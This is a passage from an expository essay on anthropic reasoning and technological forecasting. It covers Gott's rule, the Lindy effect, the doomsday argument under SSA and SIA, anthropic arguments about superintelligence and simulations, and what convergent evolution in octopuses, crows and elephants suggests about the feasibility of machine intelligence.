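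The physicist Carlton Caves based a bet on this weakness. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) lists 24 dogs belonging to members of his department, six of them more than ten years old. The rule gives each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Under the rule, Gott could expect to gain $500 on each bet, or $3,000 in all. He declined, saying "I don't do bets". *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six dogs died too soon for Gott to have won any of the bets.

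Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and not to the oldest or youngest, which are special by definition. He expected at least 22 of the 24 to fall within the 95% range. That is a fair defence of the rule as a claim about a mixed group. But Gott also says that it should work for "your dog", and an owner who knows that the dog is 12 is in the same position as Caves. Nearly every technology forecaster is in that position too, because they know the technology's age.

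### The assumption about lifetimes

Let S(t) be the probability, judged before the thing began, that it would last at least a time t. Someone who then learns that it has reached age t should rule out all shorter lifetimes and keep the relative weights of the rest. The probability that it lasts at least Y times as long again is therefore

S((1 + Y)t) / S(t)

This equals Gott's 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means that the prior density for the total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T². Caves concludes that once the age is known, the Copernican principle adds nothing to the prediction, which comes entirely from the prior.

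Gott's own Bayesian version starts from a density proportional to 1/T, known as the Jeffreys prior. It gives the same weight to lifetimes of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years and 100 to 1,000 years, so it has no preferred time scale. Gott then multiplies it by 1/T, the chance density of catching something at a given age if its total lifetime is T. The result is proportional to 1/T², as the rule requires. (Neither prior adds up to a finite total, but the probabilities do once the present age rules out shorter lifetimes.)

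Caves objects that this ignores the fact that longer-lasting things are more likely to be around when someone looks. That likelihood is proportional to T, so it cancels the 1/T. In the headset example, a product that lasts 40 years is 40 times as likely to be on sale on a random date as one that lasts a year. Finding it on sale therefore favours the longer life by 40 to 1, which cancels the 40 to 1 in favour of the shorter life from finding it only 30 days old, and the original odds are unchanged. Thomas similarly objected that the anthropic shadow argument omits the probability that anyone would have survived to look.

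Monton and Kierland reply that Gott's prior can describe the things that exist now, in which case it already includes the extra factor. This largely resolves the mathematical dispute, since a density of 1/T among things that exist now corresponds to 1/T² among all things that ever start, if they start at a steady rate. A forecaster therefore needs to know where the prior came from. If it came from a list of every headset ever launched, a headset's current age only rules out shorter lifetimes. If it came from a survey of headsets on sale today, which overrepresents long-lived ones, a young age is also evidence for a short life.

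Monton and Kierland also defend a weaker claim than Gott's, that in many circumstances a greater age makes a longer future more likely. Someone who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has run for minutes and another that has run for years should expect the older one to outlast the other. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom they quote, would make no forecast without data on geysers. They answer that people sometimes have to judge before data are available, and that nearly everyone would be more surprised to see the old geyser stop.

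In *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), Monton and Roush had earlier called Gott's argument self-refuting and said that it wrongly assumes humanity will not last forever. In January 2005 Monton added a note to that paper saying that Gott was "mostly right" where no other information is available.

Caves accepts the rule for things with no identifiable time scale, but thinks such things are rare. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so under the rule it had an even chance of publishing for another 123 years and a 10% chance of publishing for another 1,107 or more. If an established journal instead has a constant risk of closing and lasts 60 more years on average, its chance of lasting another 123 years is 13%. The musical *Cats* had run for 6,263 days by the end of November 1999. Under the rule, it had a 20% chance of running for at least 68 more years, but it closed 285 days later.

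### The Lindy effect

The weaker claim resembles the Lindy effect, the tendency of some kinds of things to have a longer expected remaining life the older they are. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after a New York delicatessen from an anecdote about comedians' careers. The writer Nassim Taleb later popularised it with the example of a book that has been in print for 40 years and can be expected to stay in print for another 40.

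Ord points out that this stronger version, in which the expected remaining life equals the present age, can mean two incompatible things. If the average remaining life always equals the age, the chance of reaching twice the present age is 1/4. If the median remaining life equals the age, as in Gott's rule, the chance is 1/2.

Taleb explains the effect by supposing that some things grow stronger under stress. Ord shows that it can also arise when nothing grows stronger. Suppose half of new technologies are fragile, with a 20% chance of disappearing each year, and half are sturdy, with a 2% chance. A new technology of unknown type has a 46% chance of lasting ten years. By then most of the fragile ones have gone and 88% of the survivors are sturdy, so a survivor has a 73% chance of lasting another ten. The chance rises because survival is evidence that a technology is sturdy, even though the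 technology itself hasn't changed. It can't rise above 82%, the ten-year chance for a technology that is certainly sturdy.

A single technology with a constant but unknown failure rate shows the same pattern, which is how Laplace's rule leads to a Lindy effect. According to Ord, the effect can hold even if the failure rate rises with age, as long as the rise is not too steep. It does not hold if the rate rises exponentially, as the human death rate does in later life.

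Individual machines, like people, often have less time left the older they are. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) applies life tables to vehicles, which become more likely to fail as they age. A 20-year-old car will probably stop working sooner than a new one, but the fact that cars have existed for more than a century is no reason to think they will soon go out of use.

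There is little direct evidence on whether the age of a type of technology predicts how long it will last. Cook (2017), in *programming language life expectancy*, applies the Lindy effect to programming languages and notes that it is based only on survival to date, but does not test whether languages follow it. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, call the effect common in technology, but they assume it in their model of alien transmitters and do not measure it.

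The measurements are of things other than technologies. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) sorted Wikipedia text into six groups and found that in every group the rate of change fell as the text aged. The effect was strongest for highly volatile content, perhaps because editors had repeatedly approved the parts that survived. Gott cites a study by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle of 2,256 world leaders, in which time spent in power was the best predictor of how much longer a leader would stay. These results make a Lindy effect for technologies plausible, but they cannot show how strong it is.

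The cost records that Nagy and colleagues collected would not be enough to show whether a technology's present age predicts how long it will last, because they leave out technologies that disappeared early. A proper test would need a complete list of technologies, with the date when each fell out of use. That date can be hard to define, since some people still use typewriters.

### When other knowledge should replace age

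Age is most useful to someone who comes across a technology for reasons unrelated to its age, does not know how long such things usually last, and cannot tell whether it is fragile or sturdy. Gott agrees that better information should take over when it exists, and gives an example. On 27 May 1993 Bill Clinton had been president of the United States for 127 days. Gott calculated three 95% ranges for the rest of his time in office:

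| Information used | Days left in office |
|---|---|
| Clinton's 127 days so far | 3 to 4,953 |
| How long earlier presidents served | 72 to 4,295 |
| Constitutional limits and the fates of earlier presidents | 226 to 2,796 |

Clinton left office after 2,795 more days, so all three ranges were correct. But under the rule, he had an even chance of leaving within 127 days and only a 4% chance of staying as long as he did. Anyone who knew that presidents serve four-year terms could have made a much better prediction.

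Technologies seldom have a fixed end date, but forecasters usually know something about what could end them. Suppose a method of storing data has been in use for 50 years, and a rival that does the same job at a tenth of the cost goes on sale next month. The 50 years of use are good evidence that the old method does not easily fail on its own, but it never faced such a cheap competitor in that time. Users' reasons for staying or switching now matter far more to a forecast than the method's age.

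Human spaceflight is a less extreme case. Gott's rule now gives it an even chance of continuing beyond 2091. That is a reasonable first guess for someone who knows only that it began in 1961. A better forecast would consider how many countries can launch people independently, who pays for the flights, and whether one accident or budget cut could stop all of the flights.

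## Does our place among all observers limit the technological future?

Gott's rule uses a thing's age to predict how much longer it will last, while the doomsday argument uses a person's place in the order of all human births to predict how many people are still to be born. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie became its strongest defender. It matters for technology because most of the ways the human population could become vastly larger, such as settling other planets, depend on machines that do not exist yet.

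The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that there have been about 117 billion human births, or roughly 100 billion. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, compares two possible totals for all the people who will ever live: 200 billion if humanity dies out soon, and 200 trillion if it lasts. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, a person is equally likely to have any place in the birth order. The chance of having one's own birth rank is then 1 in 200 billion on the small total and 1 in 200 trillion on the large one, so

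odds of the small total after = odds before × 1,000

Someone who gave the small total a 10% chance must raise that to 99.1%. Someone who gave it 0.1% must raise it to 50%.

Bischoff (2026), in *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, uses a simpler version that needs no list of possible totals. It starts from a 95% chance that we are not among the first 5% of all people ever to be born. If we are not, the total is at most 20 times the 117 billion born so far, which leaves about 2.2 trillion births. At about 130 million births a year, those would take 17,100 years.

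### How SIA cancels the shift

Under SIA, a person should favour the large total before considering their birth rank, because it contains a thousand times as many people. Their birth rank then favours the small total by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

| Principle | P(small total) before birth rank | P(small total) after birth rank |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, all humans | 10% | 99.1% |
| SIA | 0.01% | 10% |

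Olum defends SIA with a version of God's Coin Toss in which the coin decides whether a researcher moves ten or a thousand volunteers into the numbered rooms. As with Burock's numbered balls, the right answer depends on how the volunteers are chosen. SIA gives the right answer if the researcher picks them at random from a large pool, and SSA does if the researcher promised you a place whichever way the coin fell. Olum thinks that existing is like being picked at random, since nobody was promised that they would be born. Also, at most nine other people could have had the same promise as you, so most of the thousand could not reason as you do.

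The newest treatment, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026), keeps the shift toward smaller populations. It multiplies the chance that a person with exactly your life exists by the chance of picking that person from everyone who ever lives. Your life includes your birth rank, so only one position in history could contain it, and a larger population does not make it more likely to exist. The chance of picking that person is 1/N, where N is the total population. Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) leaves out the picking step, and the shift disappears. Brewer and colleagues describe the 1/N penalty on large populations as mild, but it is still a factor of a thousand between Olum's two totals.

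Both principles have odd consequences. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of having already exploded in a way that would damage the Earth without killing everyone. Governments firmly plan to settle space if it has, which would raise the total number of people who ever live from 200 billion to 200 trillion. Under SSA, the chance that the star exploded then drops from 90% to 0.9%, although nobody has looked at the star. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a similar case in which a device will destroy humanity if some unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and save it if the digit is odd. The doomsday argument would make us confident that the digit is even. Bostrom replies that the probabilities in such cases describe beliefs, not physical influence. On this reading the plan doesn't affect the star, but the belief about the star is still hard to accept.

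A drawback of SIA is that it favors worlds with many observers. Brewer and colleagues imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a cell. At first, her uncertainty about how often life arises on a suitable planet spans many orders of magnitude. Under Neal's method, which acts like SIA here, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand such planets. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* concludes that the arguments for SIA are either flawed or inconclusive, and that anyone who wants to avoid the doomsday argument needs another way to do so.

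### From births to technologies

The larger a possible future is, the more strongly the doomsday argument counts against it. The table compares several futures against a total of 200 billion people. The figure of 10¹⁸ comes from Ćirković's *Forecast for the Next Eon*. The last two figures come from Lacki's *The Noonday Argument* (2021), which gives them as populations at a single time.

| Future | People | Factor against it |
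|---|---|---|
| Long survival | 200 trillion | 1,000 |
| Settlement of the galaxy | 10¹⁸ | 5 million |
| A crowded galaxy | 10²⁰ | 500 million |
| Many galaxies, with engineering on the scale of stars | 10⁵⁰ | 5 × 10³⁸ |

Someone who started with even odds between the smallest future and a settled galaxy of 10¹⁸ people would end up giving the settled galaxy a chance of about 1 in 5 million. Neal notes that the effect is large even if people only make full use of our own solar system. Digital minds raise the same problem without space travel, because a computer that can run one mind could presumably run many copies.

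Lacki objects that no ordinary evidence could outweigh factors of this size. If astronomers discovered a society that spanned a galaxy, a follower of the argument would have to conclude that the astronomers had faked the data, because even a hoax with a one-in-a-billion chance would be far more likely than a society with so many observers.

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen reaches a similar forecast by considering people's importance instead of their birth order. Each of us should think it very unlikely that we are among the most important people who will ever live. Mogensen argues that, given some assumptions about our period of history, this should raise our confidence that humanity will die out within a few hundred years.

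### Why are we not in a large civilisation?

Even under SSA, the doomsday shift disappears if the universe contains many civilisations, some short-lived and some long-lived. Every civilisation that reaches 100 billion births has one person with that birth rank, so having it is no evidence of which kind of civilisation one is in. But the existence of many civilisations creates another problem, which Olum describes in a later paper, *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*.

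Most versions of inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, imply that the universe is infinite. Some civilisations would then be billions of years older than ours, with plenty of time to fill their galaxies. A galaxy like ours has about 10¹¹ stars. If 1% of them have a suitable planet, and each planet holds 10¹⁰ people, the civilisation has 10¹⁹ people. Olum cautiously assumes that 90% of existing civilisations are still small, with 10¹⁰ people each. Then

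people in large civilisations / people in small ones = (0.1 × 10¹⁹) / (0.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 10⁸

We live in a small civilisation, but only about one person in a hundred million does. If a few civilisations spread to other galaxies or capture most of their stars' light, the proportion falls to one in a billion or less.

Olum considers ten possible explanations and finds none of them fully satisfactory. One is that almost no civilisation becomes large, but this requires something to stop all but one in a billion. Nine separate obstacles that each stop 90% of civilisations would be enough, and Olum thinks such a combination may be the best explanation, though still a stretch. Another is that we should count ourselves as a typical civilisation instead of as typical individuals. Olum answers that someone who joins an experiment with equal numbers of groups of 10 and groups of 1,000 should still expect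 to be in a large group.

Giving up typicality altogether is also hard. In an infinite universe, somebody observes every possible result of every experiment. Unless we assume that our own results are typical, no experiment could count against any theory, because we might always be the unlucky observers.

For a forecaster, the conclusion depends on which premise was weakest to begin with. Suppose someone gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that so few civilisations become large, and a 1 in 10 chance that this kind of typicality reasoning is mistaken. If our position is unsurprising in either case, then a mistake in the reasoning remains about a hundred times as probable as a universe with almost no large civilisations. SIA, which Olum accepts, also removes the implication for space settlement. A universe in which a tenth of civilisations fill their galaxies contains about as many people in our position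 as one in which none do, provided both have the same number of young civilisations. SIA therefore gives almost no reason to prefer the universe without settlement. (Together with the absence of visible aliens, however, SIA supports a pessimistic forecast of its own.)

### An argument against superintelligence

*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) notes that if machine minds commonly outlast their makers, a randomly chosen observer may well be artificial. In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) reasons that because we are not artificial, such minds are probably rare.

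Pereira first has to explain why we find ourselves human, since other animals greatly outnumber people. He proposes sampling conscious experience in proportion to the size of the mind having it. A random point on the Earth's surface will probably be in water, even though there are more countries than oceans. Similarly, a random piece of experience might well be human if human minds are much larger than those of mice.

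Here, a superintelligent AI is one at least as far above the cleverest human in intelligence as that human is above a mouse. The argument has three premises. First, if people create one superintelligent AI, many will follow. Second, if there are many, they will account for most conscious experience. Third, they probably do not account for most conscious experience, since we find ourselves human. Pereira concludes that we will probably not create even one.

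The premise that many AIs would follow is less important than it seems, because a single AI could have a mind so large that it dominated the population of observers by itself. An AI could also be a modest addition to that population if most computing power went to other uses, but then our being human would be no evidence against it.

The premise that the machines would dominate conscious experience requires them to be conscious. Pereira considers the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written instructions. Searle concludes that a computer, which also just follows instructions, understands nothing. A common reply is that a single neuron understands nothing either, and understanding belongs to the whole system. Pereira adds that even if Searle is right about digital computers, engineers could build a conscious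 machine that works more like a brain.

But the argument counts against advanced AI only if that AI would be conscious. The forum post *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* starts from much the same observation and concludes that advanced AI may arrive without being conscious. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives 50% to no superintelligence, 25% to conscious superintelligence and 25% to unconscious superintelligence, and that finding oneself human practically rules out the conscious kind. The probability of no superintelligence then rises to 67%. The probability of superintelligence falls from 50% to 33%, all of it for the unconscious kind, and a larger number of future machine minds would not lower it further.

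The remaining premise, that our being human is evidence about how common such minds are, depends on weighting observers by size of mind. Pereira suggests measuring size with Φ, a quantity from one theory of consciousness, but leaves open whether human experience would outweigh that of other animals. Since Pereira introduces the weighting to make humans typical, our typicality only weakly supports any further conclusion. Pereira's claim is also about minds across the whole universe, so our own civilisation could still be one of a few that create superintelligence.

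### Do machines belong in the reference class?

Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, people spread through space until 200 trillion have lived, and no machine minds ever exist. In the other, machines replace people after 200 billion human births, and 200 quadrillion machine minds follow. What should a person with birth rank 100 billion expect?

| Rule | Future favoured |
|---|---|
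| SSA, humans only | Machines replace people, by 1,000 to 1 |
| SSA, humans and machines | People spread through space, by 1,000 to 1 |
| SSA, humans, machines and a billion billion past animals | People spread through space, by 1.2 to 1 |
| SIA | Neither |

Adding machines to the reference class reverses the forecast. If the class also includes animals, nearly all of that effect disappears, because animals make the class so large that 200 quadrillion machines make little difference to it.

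Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. On their view, a question about machines requires a class that includes machines, conscious or not, just as a geologist can treat a rock as representative of other rocks even though rocks are not conscious. This is a reasonable objection to the first row. However, they reach the general result by treating the unknown quantities as proportions of a population, while the table uses fixed numbers. The second and third rows both include all the humans and machines, yet their results differ by a factor of more than 800.

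Olum regards SSA's dependence on the choice of reference class as a sign that SSA is mistaken. In one version of God's Coin Toss, God creates ten humans and, if the coin lands tails, also creates 990 chimpanzees. Under SSA, a human who wants to know how the coin landed must first decide whether chimpanzees are clever enough to belong in the reference class, despite already knowing that they are not a chimpanzee.

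*Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) argues that the reference class must contain at least every observer you could not tell apart from yourself, including simulated ones. A superintelligent AI that knows what it is would not be in that minimum class, but it could have its own reference class. The forum post *Will an AGI/ASI adopt the doomsday argument?* points out that an AI might find itself exceptionally early among all AIs. By the same reasoning people use, it would then expect few successors.

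### Few births without extinction

The doomsday argument limits the number of births, not the number of years. At the present rate, another 100 billion births would take about 770 years. If people lived for 10,000 years and the population stayed at 8 billion, only 800,000 people would be born each year, and 100 billion births would take 125,000 years. Ćirković notes that the doomsday conclusion could be correct if people became immortal and the population stopped growing. It could also be correct if the population fell greatly but humanity did not go extinct.

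But it seems unfair to count a life of 10,000 years as equal to one of 80. Ćirković prefers to count observer-moments, the short stretches of experience that make up a life. Very long lives contain many observer-moments, so the argument counts against them too.

Our successors might also fall outside the reference class. In *Odds for an enlightened rather than barren future*, Haussler (2018) thinks the weakest part of the doomsday argument is the assumption that "only the dead lack curiosity". If the class is limited to people who wonder about humanity's fate, the argument implies only that few people will wonder about it later. Haussler suggests that contact between civilisations could answer such questions before newer species think to ask them.

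Olum considers a similar idea and finds it too convenient. If our reference class leaves out people who have already settled a question, it must also leave out civilisations that have already discovered a particle we are looking for. Our failure to find the particle would then be typical of the class by definition, and we could learn nothing about the particle from it.

### The Noonday Argument

Lacki uses a parable to show what is wrong with the simple version of the doomsday argument. A teacher reasons that we should not expect to live at a special time, and that the exact centre of history would be special. Since 109 billion people have been born, the teacher concludes with 95% confidence that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion, though it might be countless trillions or zero.

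The Noonday Argument is as valid as Gott's, but it leaves out the middle 5% of positions in history instead of 2.5% at each end. Lacki points out that we could also leave out the positions around any other point, such as a third of the way through. A 95% range by itself therefore gives no reason to expect a short future.

The version with explicit probabilities does not have this flaw. It relies on the factor of 1/N, which lowers the probability of a large population wherever in history a person lives. But Lacki shows that the same factor supports a much worse conclusion than doomsday, which is solipsism, the idea that you are the only conscious being. Suppose you give solipsism a one-in-a-billion chance. The chance of being you is 1 if solipsism is true, but 1 in 100 billion if you are one of 100 billion real people. The odds of solipsism therefore rise from one in a billion to 100 to 1,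 a probability of 99%. Counting observer-moments multiplies the odds by about another 3 million, in favour of the view that only your present moment of experience exists.

Brewer and colleagues accept that solipsism best fits the evidence of one's own existence, but call that evidence weak. They also think it unsurprising that a few people in unusual positions would reach false conclusions, as happens with any statistical method. That is a good answer for someone born in Monaco who overestimates its population, but it is less convincing for solipsism, since everyone who has ever lived would have the same reason to believe it.

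Lacki's solution is to state each theory in more detail. A solipsist has to specify which life the only mind is experiencing. There are about 100 billion candidates, so each detailed version starts with a hundred-billionth of solipsism's original probability, which cancels the gain. The same approach removes the doomsday shift. Whether humanity ends at 200 billion people or at 200 trillion, somebody will be the 100 billionth, so that person's existence favours neither total. An outsider who picked one human at random from all of history and got number 100 billion would have evidence for a short history, but people who find themselves at that position have not made such a draw.

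### Simulations as a limit on forecasts

In 2003 Bostrom published an argument that also depends on counting observers but does not predict any particular future. According to its plain-language version, *The Simulation Argument*, at least one of three statements is true: species at our stage have a negligible chance of surviving to technological maturity, almost no mature civilisations are interested in running simulations of minds like ours, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

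Let f be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that reach maturity, g the fraction of those that run simulations of people like their ancestors, and n the average number of such simulations that each of them runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, then among people with experiences like ours

fraction simulated = fgn / (fgn + 1)

Suppose 10% of civilisations mature, 1% of those run simulations, and each of these runs a million. That averages 1,000 simulations per civilisation, so 99.9% of people like us are simulated. For that fraction to be below 1%, with each simulating civilisation still running a million, fewer than about one civilisation in 100 million could mature and run simulations.

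Bostrom expects n to be very large because computing power could be abundant. In his 2003 paper, he estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴². At the higher estimate for the brain, simulating 100 billion lives of 50 years would take about 10³⁷ operations, which such a computer could perform in roughly a hundred-thousandth of a second. This leaves out the operations needed to simulate the surroundings. The argument also assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. If that is false, the simulations would contain no observers.

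Pereira objects that a computer cannot simulate something as complex as its own universe in real time, so more must happen in reality than in its simulations. But a simulation of our experience does not need to include every atom. Pereira accepts that a computer could simulate more minds than exist outside it by simulating their surroundings in less detail, but expects such minds to have a less detailed world than ours. It is hard to judge whether people inside would notice the missing detail.

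*Against Self-Location* (2024) disputes the final step of the simulation argument, which infers one's own chance of being simulated from the fraction of people who are simulated. It argues that we may rationally match our confidence to that fraction but need not, so the simulation argument establishes little by itself. An example from Leslie supports matching confidence to the fraction. Three people receive emeralds in one century, and 5,000 do in a later one. Someone who has an emerald but does not know which century it is should bet on the later one, because if everyone does so, 5,000 win and three lose. Lacki accepts counting in cases like this, where both groups definitely exist, but denies that it carries over to the doomsday argument, where the later group may never exist. The final step of the simulation argument is therefore better supported than the doomsday shift.

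The simulation argument constrains combinations of forecasts. Someone who expects many civilisations to mature and run huge numbers of conscious simulations must reject the argument's final step to be confident of living outside a simulation. But the argument does not predict when any technology will arrive, and a civilisation could mature and have no interest in simulating its ancestors.

Simulations would also weaken the case against a large future. If half of 10¹⁸ future minds were simulated people who believed they lived in the early twenty-first century, experiences like ours would be common in that future, so having them would be little evidence against it.

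### Results under different rules

The simulation constraint holds under both SSA and SIA if one accepts the final step. SIA also raises the probability of worlds with many simulations. If a world without simulations and a world with 1,000 simulated copies of our history start out equally likely, the second becomes about 1,000 times as likely as the first under SIA.

The doomsday shift is much less robust, because it depends on SSA or a similar assumption and on there being few other civilisations. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson 2016) presents a version that is meant to work under SIA as well, and forecasts a 0.2% annual risk of global catastrophe, or about 18% over a century. Simpson averages over the ways observers could be spread through space, so that favouring a larger total number of observers doesn't change the number expected here. But if SIA is applied only to people in exactly our position,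 our birth rank is still no evidence of how long our civilisation will last, and any such forecast must come from prior assumptions about the sizes of civilisations.

The case against superintelligence needs more assumptions. The reference class must include machines, and animals must not make up almost all of it. If only conscious minds count, the machines must also be conscious. Under the rules considered here, the fact that we are human is not by itself evidence against unconscious superintelligence, unless the class includes machines without minds.

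Someone unsure whether SSA or SIA is right can average their results. With equal confidence in each, the person who began with a 10% chance of the small total ends up at about 55%. More generally, anyone who gives SIA a 50% chance of being right keeps at least half of their original probability for a large future, even one with 10⁵⁰ people.

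## Does the evolution of human intelligence show that machine intelligence is feasible?

Pereira took the fact that we are human as evidence against superintelligence. Other writers take the fact that humans evolved as evidence that people can build machines as intelligent as themselves. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew an analogy with flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued from two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and that if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

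A working brain proves that matter can be arranged to produce intelligence, and no selection effect can weaken that proof. But such an arrangement could still be almost impossible to find. Arguing from human evolution that machine intelligence is feasible therefore also requires a claim about how hard the search is, and Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways of making that claim.

One version of the argument is that if evolution found human intelligence without extraordinary luck, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it. Shulman adds that evolution can only try small random changes over many generations, while engineers have theories and can plan ahead. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were hard for evolution but fairly easy for modern civilisation. On this view, engineering something should be no harder than evolving it. Shulman and Bostrom warn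 that this version relies on a separate belief in the ingenuity of engineers. Someone who held that belief strongly enough would expect AI even if evolution had needed extraordinary luck.

In the other version of the argument, engineers copy the process of evolution. They would run genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a population of candidate designs and keep the ones that perform best, until their computers had done as much searching as natural selection did. This would require little understanding of how minds work but a great deal of computing power.

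Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce us.

### Every civilisation finds that it evolved

Some animals find their way by sonar, so it seems safe to conclude that sonar is not absurdly hard to evolve. If it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. Shulman points out that the same reasoning is suspect for intelligence, because intelligent creatures always live in a world where intelligence has evolved.

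Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. If intelligence is easy to evolve, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life produce a species like ours. If it is hard, workable designs are so rare that only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces such a species. On both hypotheses, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors.

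The figure of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is an extreme example, but prominent biologists have thought human-level intelligence very improbable. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) names George Gaylord Simpson, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Ernst Mayr among those who held that very few evolutionary paths lead to it. On this view, such intelligence is unlikely to appear more than once in the visible universe.

Eric Baum estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth, and argued that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force. Shulman and Bostrom note that his argument leaves out other planets. If evolution failed to produce intelligence on enough of them, luck alone could explain its success on ours.

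The two main rules for reasoning about one's own existence give very different results here.

| Rule | Factor in favour of easy evolution |
|---|---|
| SIA | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| SSA, in a universe so large that intelligence evolves somewhere either way | 1 |
| SSA, in a universe with only 10²⁴ planets | 10⁹⁷⁶ |

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily gains a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ over the hypothesis that it rarely evolves, because it implies that many times more people in our position. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on easy evolution. SIA doesn't favour the easiest evolution, though, because if intelligence usually arose soon after a planet formed, few civilisations would appear as late as ours did. Still,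 the conclusion comes almost entirely from SIA, and hardly any fossil evidence could overturn it.

Under SSA, with people in evolved civilisations as the reference class, every member of the class finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so this finding doesn't favour either hypothesis, provided that such people exist on both. The last row of the table shows why this condition matters. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) puts the number of planets in the observable universe at no more than about 10²⁴. If there were no other planets, and intelligence evolved on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the chance of any civilisation existing would be about 1 in 10⁹⁷⁶, and the existence of one would refute the hard hypothesis. In an infinite universe, however, intelligence would evolve somewhere on either hypothesis.

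### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Someone who uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA) needs evidence about the evolution of intelligence that civilisations could have failed to find. Our own ancestors had to evolve intelligence for us to be here, but other lineages did not. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* concludes that we can argue that an evolutionary step was probable only if it happened outside our ancestral line, and suggests looking at octopuses.

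The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which was also an ancestor of earthworms. Octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have. They remember, signal to one another visually and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

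*Convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, can provide evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Suppose that ten other lineages had about the same opportunity as ours to evolve complex brains. If each had a 50% chance, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, the probability of any success would be about 1 in 100,000. Finding at least one success among the ten would therefore favour the higher chance by about 100,000 to 1. Our own success would not help us choose between the two, because we would observe it in either case.

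Intelligence could be hard to evolve for many different reasons, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that ruling out any of them lowers the total probability that it is hard. Crows and octopuses help rule out some of these reasons, although they do not show that the whole path to human intelligence was easy. Octopuses also weaken one of Mayr's arguments, that intelligence on Earth is limited to chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates. Octopuses are intelligent and are not chordates, but no octopus species has developed a civilisation.

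### Luck that the animals share with us

The calculation treats the ten lineages as independent trials, but all of them inherited whatever their common ancestor already had. Nervous systems like ours evolved only once, so their origin may have required any amount of luck. The ancestor could also have had some less obvious advantage. Eyes developed in many lineages and differ greatly between people, octopuses and fruit flies, yet they all use opsins, a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. If something similar made large brains possible, a single lucky event would explain all the clever animals.

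Engineers don't need all of this luck to build machine intelligence. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) cites Nick Lane's argument that the merger of simple cells from which complex life descends was extremely unlikely to happen twice. Engineers don't have to reproduce that merger, the origin of life or the Earth's mild climate. Shulman and Bostrom find it somewhat more plausible that the neuron poses a difficult design problem, although computer models of single neurons have predicted their behaviour impressively well.

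Another doubt is whether animal intelligence could evolve into human intelligence. A chess program plays better than any person, but nobody can make it generally intelligent by scaling up its method. Crow and octopus brains may have similar limits that their behaviour does not reveal.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve. People have driven many species to extinction and already occupy the niche of a dominant, tool-using animal. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second from evolving, most civilisations will find no other intelligent species on their planet, however easy the final steps to intelligence were.

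A writer on an internet forum objects that crows, elephants and humans may all owe their intelligence to the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Estimates from fossils suggest that brain size relative to body size stagnated throughout that age and began to rise after the extinction. If dinosaurs had been holding back intelligence in every lineage, its later appearances are not independent of one another. The writer admits that the data are old and do not cover octopuses, whose soft bodies leave few fossils. Even if the objection is right, engineers do not face competition between animals. Such competition would make civilisations rarer without making intelligent designs harder to find.

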